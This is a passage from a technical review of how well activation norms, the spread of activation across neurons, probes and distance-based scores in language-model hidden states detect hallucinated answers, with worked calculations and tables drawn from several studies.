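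Korun's results give a rough idea of how much the norms vary. If the norms were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.64 with these gaps would imply a standard deviation of about 5% to 7% of the mean. With that standard deviation, the 5% gap in LLaMA would give an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.76. The real AUROC could be well outside this range, because Korun used a different model and averaged over many generated tokens, while Cheang and colleagues measured the tokens of a name.

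*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) examined Llama models given a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, and found no significant difference in the L1 or L2 norm of the hidden states between cases where the model followed the passage and cases where it followed its memory. The skewness of the hidden states, which measures how lopsided the distribution of their values is, did differ. So recalling a fact from memory doesn't by itself seem to produce a larger norm than copying one from the prompt.

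In the last layers, larger norms can accompany greater uncertainty. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that norms rose sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers and were larger when a model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. In those layers of four Qwen and Llama models, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. This doesn't contradict the result for names, which concerns other tokens and mostly earlier layers. But a developer who treated small norms in late layers as a sign of ignorance during reasoning might withhold the model's most confident steps and keep the doubtful ones.

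### What trained detectors pick up

Cheang and colleagues also tested how well five detectors, none of which is the norm, separate correct answers from each kind of error. Three are probes trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. One probe reads the hidden states of the last token of the subject's name in three consecutive layers, another reads the attention from the prompt's last token to the name, and the third reads the final hidden state of the prompt's last token. The other two detectors are the probability of the answer and the average monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Each cell gives the average AUROC over five random splits of the data.

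| Detector | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The AUROC ranges from 0.81 to 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and from 0.46 to 0.69 for associated ones. Some of the Mistral figures are uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 0.89 instead of 0.81 for the probe on the name and 0.81 instead of 0.84 for page views. Either way, the AUROC is much higher for unassociated hallucinations. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave similar results, with AUROCs of about 0.84 and 0.62 respectively.

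A probe can use the direction of a hidden state as well as its length, so it has much more information than the norm. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token vectors of unassociated hallucinations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the weak flow of information from the name, which leaves the vectors dominated by the wording the prompts share. A probe can learn that common direction even if all the vectors have the same length. The probe's 0.93 therefore can't be used in place of the missing AUROC for the norm.

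The figures for unassociated hallucinations also overstate everyday performance, because the labelling rule removed the wrong answers that depended most on the name, which are the hardest to tell from correct answers. When Cheang and colleagues trained and tested LLaMA's detectors on a mixture of both kinds of error, the AUROC for unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The same contrast appeared when they trained LLaMA itself to decline. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each answer with a refusal, together with 1,000 correct answers that they left unchanged. A second copy learned from associated hallucinations in the same way. They then tested the models on 200 new prompts of each type:

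| Errors used to teach refusal | Unassociated hallucinations refused | Associated hallucinations refused | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

The first copy learned to refuse most guesses, but it refused associated hallucinations no more often than correct answers. It also refused almost three in ten questions that the original model had answered correctly. The second copy had examples of the errors it was supposed to catch and still missed two thirds of the new ones.

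### Is the norm measuring knowledge or fame?

People whom the training text mentions often are likely to be both familiar to the model and easier to answer questions about. Cheang and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in norms. They divided LLaMA's subjects into three groups by page views, which they used as a stand-in for how often each person appeared in the training data:

| Completion | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
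|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Correct answers and associated hallucinations both occur mostly on questions about well-known people. Associated hallucinations make up 29% of errors on the most-viewed subjects. The errors that detectors miss are therefore most common on the subjects users may ask about most.

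A simple calculation shows that fame alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose every famous name has a norm of 100 and every obscure name a norm of 92, regardless of whether the model knows the fact. Take equal numbers of the least-viewed and most-viewed subjects, and leave out the middle group. The average norms are then:

- Correct answers: (5 × 92 + 52 × 100) / 57 = 99.3
- Associated hallucinations: (1 × 92 + 14 × 100) / 15 = 99.5
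- Unassociated hallucinations: (94 × 92 + 34 × 100) / 128 = 94.1

The ratios to correct answers are 1.00 for associated hallucinations and 0.95 for unassociated ones, the same as in LLaMA's middle layers. The ratios in this example don't depend on whether the model knows the particular fact.

The calculation shows only that fame alone could explain the difference in norms. Testing whether it does would require comparing norms among equally well-known people. If correct answers still had larger norms than guesses, the norm would carry some information about the fact itself. Cheang and colleagues don't make this comparison. For the claim that names seen more often have larger norms, they cite Kang and colleagues, who measured norms only in image models.

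Page views are a fairly good substitute for training frequency, at least for well-known subjects. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their frequency in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probability that 22 models gave to a name. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models and also found a strong correlation with Wikipedia popularity, but it warns that popularity becomes unreliable for rarely mentioned subjects. Those subjects produce most of the unassociated hallucinations, so a comparison within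 the least-viewed group would need counts from the training data.

The detection results also suggest that much of what a detector picks up from a name is how famous it is. For unassociated hallucinations in LLaMA, page views alone had an AUROC of 0.87, and a probe trained on the name's full hidden states reached only 0.91. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who had written academic papers, and its probes separated real from invented author names with AUROCs of about 0.82. The study describes this effect as modest and secondary to the encoding of a paper's prevalence in hidden states.

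*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison, although it tests probes rather than norms. Across all questions, a probe on the hidden state was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best baseline built from features of the prompt. Among obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline. Both differences were within the noise, so among questions of similar obscurity, the hidden state did not measurably help identify the ones the model could answer.

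A model's familiarity with a subject involves more than having seen the words in a question. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often the text of each question occurred in a model's training data. These counts predicted correct answers to open-ended questions with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and had no measurable relationship with correctness when the model had to extract the answer from a passage. The page-view results used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the counts give little reason to think that common wording alone explains why models do better on well-known people.

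If the norm does measure familiarity, it could still help flag questions about people the model has barely encountered, but it would be a poor guide to individual facts about everyone else. The model gave wrong answers to 48% of the questions about the most-viewed subjects, and a threshold that accepted all of those subjects would let these answers through. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found the same limit with a different measure, the spread of activation across neurons. That measure separated famous from obscure people but did not reliably separate right from wrong answers about the famous ones.

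Word order can make it impossible to tell from a norm measured on the subject's name whether the model knows a particular fact. In "[Subject]'s father is", the subject's name comes first, and a token can't attend to later tokens, so the name's hidden states are identical whether the next word is "father", "mother" or "spouse". If the model knows one of these facts but not the others, a norm measured on the name can't be used to distinguish them. In "The name of the father of [subject] is", the subject's name comes after the relation, so its hidden states can reflect which fact the prompt asks for.

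## Does the spread of activation across neurons say more than its size?

Two activation vectors can have the same norm but very different spreads across neurons, so the spread might show that a model is outside its knowledge when the norm does not. Brzezinka used the spread to separate famous Polish names from invented ones almost perfectly. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that it changes with the difficulty of a question. Neither study shows that the spread can detect wrong answers, and their results conflict on whether familiar material makes activation more or less concentrated.

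### Three measures of concentration

All three measures start from each coordinate's share of the vector's squared length:

p_i = a_i² / (a₁² + … + a_d²)

The shares p_i add up to 1. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of their squares, Σ p_i². Spectral entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. Top-k energy is the sum of the largest k% of the shares. A concentrated vector has high IPR, high top-k energy and low spectral entropy.

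| Quantity | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 5 | 5 |
| IPR | 1 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of active coordinates (1/IPR) | 1 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy | 0 | 1.39 |
| Top-25% energy | 1 | 0.25 |

Multiplying a vector by ten changes its norm but none of these other measures. RMSNorm removes differences in length between hidden states, so it changes their concentration only through its gains.

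Massive activations can still distort measures of concentration. The hidden state in the earlier example, with 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000, has an IPR of 0.99 even though its other coordinates are all equal. Anyone who measures concentration has to decide whether to clip such values first.

The vocabulary in this area is inconsistent. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses "sparsity" to mean a large share of zeros, while Jin and colleagues call a vector sparse if a few coordinates dominate it, even when none is zero. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* uses "dispersion" to mean the average cosine distance between many hidden vectors. In this section, "dispersion" means how evenly activation is spread within one vector.

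### Famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka used an analogy from physics to suggest that recalling a fact might excite a compact group of neurons, while making one up might involve weak activity everywhere. He tested this on four Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he collected 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He asked each model who or what each name refers to and requested a one-sentence answer, for a total of 504 prompts per model.

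Brzezinka measured the neurons inside each feed-forward block, just after their activation function, at the prompt point. A feed-forward block expands a token's vector into a longer list of neurons, then converts that list back into an update to the residual stream, so these neurons are separate from the stream itself. To limit the effect of massive activations, he clipped the largest 1% of values before computing IPR and spectral entropy.

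For every model and category, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The table gives the results for athletes.

| Model | Famous vs invented | Same, with the layer chosen on other names | Ceiling for shuffled labels | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.713 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
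| 7B | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.705 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.709 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

The third and fourth columns test whether the best result could be due to luck. The 4.5B model has 60 layers, so two measures give 120 candidate scores, and with only 84 names, one of them could separate the groups by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and picked the best layer and measure again each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the best AUROC was at most about 0.70 to 0.72, and no shuffle matched the real result. He also chose the layer and measure on a random half of the names and tested them on the other half, which lowered the AUROC only slightly.

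The last two columns help to separate the effect of an unfamiliar subject from that of an odd input. Invented names are rare strings, and token count alone could separate famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models. But dispersion separated famous names from real but obscure ones, which contain no invented strings, as well as it separated them from invented ones. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 for the famous-obscure contrast in the two smaller models and 0.52 in the two larger ones, far below the figures for dispersion. Dispersion also separated obscure names from invented ones to some extent, although the models have almost no knowledge of either. Evidently, something about the invented strings or some faint familiarity with the real ones affects the score.

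Results from Gemma-4, a model family without a Polish focus, support the familiarity interpretation. The average AUROC for separating famous from invented names was 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one. It was lowest for athletes and musicians, categories in which the famous names are known mainly in Poland.

The scores are less robust than the headline figures suggest. In the 11B model, IPR had an AUROC of 0.972, but spectral entropy reached only 0.896. In the 1.5B model, clipping the top 5% of values instead of the top 1% reduced spectral entropy's AUROC at the chosen layer to 0.509, about chance, although another layer still reached 0.910. Brzezinka calls the measures unsupervised because computing them needs no labels, but he used labelled names to choose the layer and the measure, and a developer with a different model would need labelled names too.

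Brzezinka didn't compare spread with a plain activation norm. His baselines were token counts, the entropy of the first answer token, and several measures of attention and of intermediate predictions. Famous names are easy to distinguish from invented ones, so the norm might also have done well. The study shows that spread can detect unfamiliar names, but not whether it does so better than the norm.

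### Wrong answers about famous people

The models often recognised a famous athlete but still got the facts wrong. For example, some answers included a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and had another language model judge them. An answer could leave out facts and still count as correct, but not if it invented significant achievements. The 1.5B model got all five answers right for 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the 11B model did so for 33. Dispersion separated famous from invented names about equally well in both models, so it can't be measuring factual reliability, which was much higher in the larger one.

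He then looked only at famous athletes and tested whether dispersion could distinguish those the model always got right from those it sometimes got wrong. In the 11B model, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.681, against 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token. Dispersion did best at one of the very first layers, where the model has barely begun to process the question, so even that result may be noise.

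Changing the model, or the number of correct answers required, didn't give a clearer result. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side, the better dispersion measure had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.78. Shuffled labels produced values of about 0.70 with 84 names, and AUROC varies more by chance with only 42. A probe reached 0.929 in the 11B model, but in several other comparisons probes did no better with the real labels than with labels shuffled once.

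Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of several sampled answers varies, predicted correctness better than dispersion did, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The comparison favours semantic entropy, because dispersion was tested only on the famous athletes. The semantic-entropy figures cover all 126, including the obscure and invented ones, whom a model almost always gets wrong. On that full set, a score could do well just by separating famous names from the rest.

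### Harder tasks and the last hidden state

Jin and colleagues measured concentration elsewhere, in the residual stream at the last layer and last token, just before the model predicts its next token. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, mostly with prompts that asked for an answer without written reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when the models reasoned step by step. They made tasks harder in four ways.

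| Source of difficulty | Comparison | Effect on the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Harder reasoning | Five levels of maths problems in the MATH-500 test | Concentration rose with the level |
| More answer choices | 10, 15 or 20 options for the same question | Concentration rose at each step |
| Conflicting information | Context that contradicts the model's knowledge, or agrees with it | Top-10% energy was about 0.05 higher with a conflict |
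| Longer context | Background text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Concentration rose in the final layers and barely changed in the middle ones |

These comparisons keep the question the same, as Jin and colleagues emphasise, but they change more than difficulty. Extra options and extra background both lengthen the prompt, and section four showed that a token's position can strongly affect a hidden state. Extra options also change which letters can be the next token.

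Prompt length can't explain everything, though. Another test put different contexts before simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. Top-10% energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.67 after a related true sentence, 0.69 after a false one and 0.82 after a single random word such as "Promotion". The random word made the shortest prompt and produced the most concentrated state. This looks like a response to odd input. The false sentence, which is closer to a problem of knowledge, had a much smaller effect.

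### Strong averages, weak detector

On MATH-500, the correlation between difficulty level and each measure of concentration was stronger than 0.89 in absolute value for Qwen2.5-7B. That correlation appears to compare the averages of the five levels, and Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy on individual examples, so it doesn't show that concentration would reliably detect the difficulty of a single problem.

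Averaging hides the variation between questions. Suppose the five levels have average top-10% energies of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, and individual problems vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.05. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the level is 1. Across individual problems, assuming equal numbers at each level, the correlation is

√(0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.0025)) ≈ 0.27

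where 0.0002 is the variance between the level averages and 0.0025 is the variance within a level. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC for telling the hardest level from the easiest is 0.71. For two neighbouring levels it is 0.56. More problems per level would make the averages more precise without improving the detector at all.

Results on DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with difficulty scores from about 1 to 10, are consistent with this. For 10,000 problems given to Qwen2.5-7B, every correlation had a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷. Such correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they need not be strong, since with this many problems a correlation of about 0.23 gives a p-value that small. For two smaller models, Jin and colleagues report the size of the correlations with difficulty. Effective rank here is the exponential of spectral entropy divided by the number of coordinates,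 so it is high when activation is evenly spread.

| Model and layer | Average absolute value of a coordinate | Top-10% energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | −0.08 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | −0.38 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.13 means that top-10% energy accounts for less than 2% of the variation in difficulty. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that the harder of two random problems has the higher energy is

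1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.59 for the 1.5B model, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Difficulty is also only a proxy for error, since a model can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one. Jin and colleagues leave the relationship between concentration and hallucination to future work.

The table also includes a rare comparison of spread with something close to size, the average absolute value, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of coordinates. This average tracked difficulty better than top-10% energy in the 1.5B model and worse in the 3B model. It isn't a pure measure of length, because concentration lowers it too. For example, (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have length 5, but their average absolute values are 1.25 and 2.5. Still, these results give no reason to prefer spread in general.

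Evidence from image classifiers is also mixed. On ImageNet, dividing the L1 norm by the number of active neurons turned a nearly useless detector into a good one. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, Park and colleagues found that the same change raised the average AUROC only from 0.924 to 0.949, although it lowered FPR95 from 43.0% to 30.1%.

A weak signal can be good enough when mistakes do little harm. Jin and colleagues used top-k energy to choose worked examples about as difficult as the question and put them in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative they tested, a difference of seven problems out of 500. A badly chosen example may not hurt the answer much, but a detector that withholds answers loses a correct one every time it raises a false alarm.

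### An explanation from training

Jin and colleagues argue that networks learn to spread activation more evenly on familiar inputs. To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. Logical rules connect the relations. For example, if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z. The model sees an entity and a relation and has to predict the other entity. They tested the models on facts from training, new facts that follow from long rules, and new facts that follow from short ones.

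Only the largest network, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed a consistent pattern. After 2,500 training steps, its results were:

| Test items | Accuracy | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from training | 81% | 29.60% |
| New facts from long rules | 63% | 29.75% |
| New facts from short rules | 38% | 30.11% |

The order agrees with the theory, but the whole range is half a percentage point. The hardest items are hard because their rules are short. Short rules apply so widely that a question often has several valid answers, while long rules usually leave only a few. The higher concentration may therefore come mostly from competing answers rather than unfamiliarity.

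Jin and colleagues tracked the large network on training examples for 5,000 steps and found two phases. Top-5% energy rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near chance to above 60%. Energy then fell back to 0.278, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. They interpret the rise as the network selecting useful features and the fall as it distributing what it has learned over more coordinates. They argue that unfamiliar inputs don't go through enough of the second phase, so their energy stays concentrated.

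Activation was almost exactly as concentrated at the end of training as at the start. An even spread can't by itself indicate familiarity, since an untrained network has it too.

Their mathematical account describes a simplified model with weight decay. It follows N, the average absolute value of the coordinates over all training examples (slightly smoothed so that it has a derivative):

rate of change of N = −D − C + R

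D is the effect of the loss gradient, C is the shrinkage from weight decay, and R covers other effects. C is roughly proportional to N. Early in training, while N is large, C outweighs the other terms and N falls. Later, if some examples remain hard and their gradients push the active coordinates further from zero, D becomes negative enough to make N rise.

The proof matches the experiment poorly in three ways. N depends on scale, so it can fall when the whole vector shrinks, even if concentration doesn't change. The first phase requires weight decay, but the toy networks were trained without any. And in the second phase, the rise comes from examples that are still hard for the model, whereas in the proposed explanation, activation spreads out on examples the model has mastered. The theorem also assumes, without showing, that training eventually produces the conditions for the second phase.

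### Why the studies point in opposite directions

Park and colleagues found that familiar images activate fewer neurons in the last hidden layer of a classifier. Brzezinka likewise recommends treating widely spread activation as a sign of an unfamiliar name. In contrast, Jin and colleagues report that states are more evenly spread on familiar material.

Park and colleagues and Jin and colleagues may disagree because they use different measures. A count of active neurons doesn't depend on how strongly each one is active, while top-k energy depends mostly on the strongest. Suppose a familiar input gives (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one gives (5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The familiar input has both fewer active neurons (2 against 5) and lower top-20% energy (0.50 against 0.96), so both findings could hold for the same vectors.

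This doesn't resolve the disagreement between Brzezinka and Jin and colleagues, because Jin's effective rank uses the same entropy formula as Brzezinka's spectral entropy. Brzezinka and Jin's team applied the formula to different vectors and drew opposite conclusions.

The activation function is a less likely cause. The image classifiers used ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, so the active ones are easy to count. The function in Bielik's feed-forward blocks rarely gives an exact zero, so a simple count would include nearly every neuron. Despite this difference, Brzezinka's result has the same direction as that of Park and colleagues, so smoother activation functions don't seem to reverse the effect by themselves.

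The place of measurement is a better candidate. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds its own pattern to the residual stream, so concentration among neurons doesn't imply concentration in the stream. Suppose one neuron writes the pattern (1, 1) and another writes (1, −1):

| Input | Neuron activations | IPR of neurons | Update to the residual stream | IPR of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 0) | 1 | (3, 3) | 0.5 |
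| Unfamiliar | (3, 3) | 0.5 | (6, 0) | 1 |

In this example, the familiar input produces activation that is more concentrated among the neurons but less concentrated in the residual stream, so Brzezinka's finding and that of Jin and colleagues would both be correct.

The correlations between difficulty and concentration also depend on depth. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they were weak and had the opposite sign from those at the last layer. The last layer's state directly determines the next token. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that a few of this state's coordinates have extreme values for most inputs and favour common words, and that the other coordinates have to outweigh them when the model predicts a less common word. If a model lacks the information to do so, those few coordinates may dominate and make the state more concentrated. This could explain why Jin and colleagues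 see the clearest effect at the last layer, but they didn't test it.

The inputs differ too. Brzezinka varied whether the model had encountered a name, while Jin and colleagues mostly varied how hard a task was. A hard geometry problem may contain only familiar words and ideas, and a question about an unknown village can be short and simple. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to measure the neurons and the last hidden state on the same prompts, with and without clipping.

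Until then, a developer can't assume that a concentrated vector means a familiar subject. Brzezinka's AUROCs don't show whether familiar subjects produce more or less concentrated vectors either, because he scored a separation the same whichever group had the higher values. In a follow-up on names of graded popularity, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) used labelled names to set the direction for each model. Dispersion still tracked popularity only weakly in models not adapted to Polish.

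## Can hidden states flag an error once the model is writing its answer?

Hidden states can sometimes flag an error in the answer, but the scores that need no training are often weak and inconsistent about what indicates an error. Unlike a score taken at the prompt point, a score taken from the answer could in principle separate right sampled answers to a question from wrong ones, because answers that differ in their words also differ in their hidden states.

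### What writing changes

The hidden states of each new token depend on the words the model has already written. Suppose a violinist called Edith Marlow was born in 1942, and a model writes: "Edith Marlow was born in York in 1952. She joined the city orchestra at the age of 20, in 1972." Both years are wrong, but 1972 follows from the false birth year and her age. A detector that looks for signs of doubt might find some at 1952 and none at 1972, because the false birth year is already part of the context by then.

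Early mistakes can be hard to undo. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied long chains of written reasoning about internet standards. When they edited flawed chains to correct the errors, the model accepted about 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of them reversed the hallucination. In many of the other cases, the model introduced new errors later.

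The model computes the hidden state for "1952" only after choosing that token, so a detector that reads this state can stop the next word but not the false date itself.

A model computes the same hidden states for a text whether it wrote the text or is only reading it. Researchers can therefore run any finished answer through a model and score it, a procedure known as teacher forcing. This makes experiments much easier, but a detector that does well on errors someone else inserted could miss the model's own. An inserted error may contradict something the model has learned, while the model's own errors often occur because it has learned nothing about the fact in question.

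### One false date among many tokens

To judge a whole answer, a detector has to combine the scores of its tokens, which is called pooling. Suppose ordinary tokens score 1 and the false year, a single token, scores 5. In a biography of 25 tokens, the average is (24 × 1 + 5)/25 = 1.16. In one of 200 tokens, it is 1.02, so the false year barely raises it. *CLAWS* (2025) describes the same problem for entropy, where averaging over a whole response dilutes a short hallucination.

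The highest token score is 5 in both biographies, so taking the maximum still reveals the false date in each. But it creates a different length effect, because longer answers are more likely to cause false alarms. If each correct token independently has a 1% chance of scoring above 4, a correct biography of 25 tokens has a 22% chance of a false alarm, and one of 200 tokens has an 87% chance.

A score that only tracks the length of a text can appear to detect hallucinations, because many test collections label a text as hallucinated if it contains at least one error. If every sentence has a 5% chance of being wrong, a text of 5 sentences has a 23% chance of getting that label, and a text of 20 sentences has a 64% chance.

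Word choice has a similar effect. In Korun's GPT-2 experiment, the length of the generated words' input vectors separated the technical prompts from the others with a typical rank-biserial correlation of 0.55 to 0.61, or an AUROC of about 0.8. These vectors are the same in every context, so the difference reflects only which words the model chose. A detector that averages norms over an answer could therefore pick up rare vocabulary.

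### Distance from correct answers

The first distance scores for generated text grew out of work on unusual inputs. In 2022, Ren and colleagues studied selective generation, in which a system scores a model's outputs and withholds the worst ones. Their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, proposed a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance:

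relative distance = distance to the task's training data − distance to background data

The background data can be general web text. Subtracting the distance to the background data helps when a vector is unusual for reasons unrelated to the task, because such a vector is far from both sets.

This approach used one vector per text, essentially an average over its tokens. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested such distances on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. On most of their datasets, rejecting the most distant answers worked no better than rejecting answers at random. The main exception was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

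They made two changes. The first was to compute a distance for each generated token and average the distances afterwards:

score = (1/T) Σ (h_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h_t − μ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, h_t is the hidden state of token t at one layer, and μ and the matrix Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference vectors (the first Σ is a sum over tokens). Averaging the hidden states before measuring distance can give a different score from averaging the tokens' squared distances. Suppose an answer has two tokens, one 3 units to the left of the reference mean and the other 3 units to the right. Their average lies on the mean, so its distance is zero, but the average of their squared distances is 9. More generally, if both methods use the same reference mean and covariance, the token-level score equals the squared distance of the average vector plus the spread of the tokens around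 that average.

For their second change, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the general training text in the reference set with tokens from answers that the same model had got right. On two datasets, this improved the results by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. The distance now measures how far an answer lies from the model's known correct answers, not only how unusual the text is, so computing it requires labelled answers.

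Their full method computes these distances at every layer, compresses them into ten numbers and trains a linear regression to predict the answer's quality. The table gives the results for Llama with the relative distance, before they added the answer's probability as another input.

| Task | Dataset | Rejection score (0 = random, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | 0.61 |
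| Science questions | SciQ | 0.54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | MMLU | 0.50 |
| Short factual questions | TriviaQA | 0.39 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.25 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | CNN/DailyMail | About 0 |

The method adds about 5% to 8% to the normal running time, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers. On most datasets, training it on 200 to 500 examples worked nearly as well as training it on several thousand.

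Results depend heavily on having training examples from the task being tested. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the version that includes the answer's probability on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.12. On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, its score for factual consistency fell from 0.58 to 0.30. Averaging over tokens also still weakens the signal from a single false date. For individual claims in longer texts by Mistral 7B, the distances alone gave an AUROC of 0.65.

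### The shape of an answer

Other detectors use no reference data and measure how an answer's vectors are arranged. An early one, *INSIDE* (2024), compares several answers to the same question. Its EigenScore uses the answers' hidden states to measure how closely their meanings agree. Because a model can repeat the same false answer every time, *INSIDE* also clips extreme feature values to reduce overconfident answers.

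Sriramanan et al. (2024), in *LLM-Check*, avoided the extra sampling by scoring a single response, and report speedups of up to 45 and 450 times over other methods. One of their measures, the hidden score, starts with a table G of the dot products between every pair of token vectors in an m-token text:

hidden score = (1/m) log det G

The determinant of G is the squared volume of the box that has the token vectors as its edges. Long vectors that point in different directions span a large volume, and short or nearly parallel ones span a small volume. This can be split into two parts:

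hidden score = average of log ‖h_t‖² + (1/m) log det R

where R contains the cosines of the angles between the vectors. The first part is an activation norm in another form. For two vectors of length 5 at right angles, the hidden score is 3.22. If the cosine between them is 0.6, it falls to 3.00. Doubling both lengths then raises it to 4.38, so a difference in norm can easily outweigh a difference in angle.

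*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) treats a high hidden score as the warning sign. That would conflict with the norm result for names, where guesses had slightly shorter vectors. If the vectors in a false answer were shorter too, the first part of the formula would lower the hidden score instead of raising it.

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, removed the influence of overall length. They put the token vectors in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much activation lies along each of the matrix's main directions, from largest to smallest. The D-Score counts the directions that are not much weaker than the first:

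D-Score = number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

Suppose the singular values are 100, 40, 12 and 3, and the tolerance τ is 10. The first three are at least a tenth of the largest, so the D-Score is 3. Doubling every vector doesn't change the D-Score, but a massive activation at one token can distort it. If the activation raised the largest value to 500, only values of at least 50 would count, and the D-Score would fall to 1.

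Raimondi and colleagues treat a high count as a warning. They reason that when a text contradicts something the model has learned, the model's hidden states carry both the claim and some counter-evidence, which adds directions. They prove that the score rises if the added directions are strong enough and at right angles to the existing ones. But if the model has learned nothing about Edith Marlow, its hidden states carry no counter-evidence to the false year. So the D-Score is meant for errors that contradict what the model has learned, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss others.

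The D-Score was tested on texts from two annotated collections, using three models. On FAVA, which contains factual errors, its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the hidden score. On summaries from RAGTruth, where a claim must follow from a source document, the D-Score's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.62. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of the error-free FAVA texts, it detected only 13% to 18% of the texts with errors.

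Even these figures may be too high. They come from the best layer for each model, although nearby layers and tolerances gave similar results in one test. Text length could also inflate them. A text of T tokens can have at most T active directions, and both collections label a text by whether it contains any error, so longer texts could have higher scores and more errors for unrelated reasons. Raimondi and colleagues recommend calibrating the score by length in future work.

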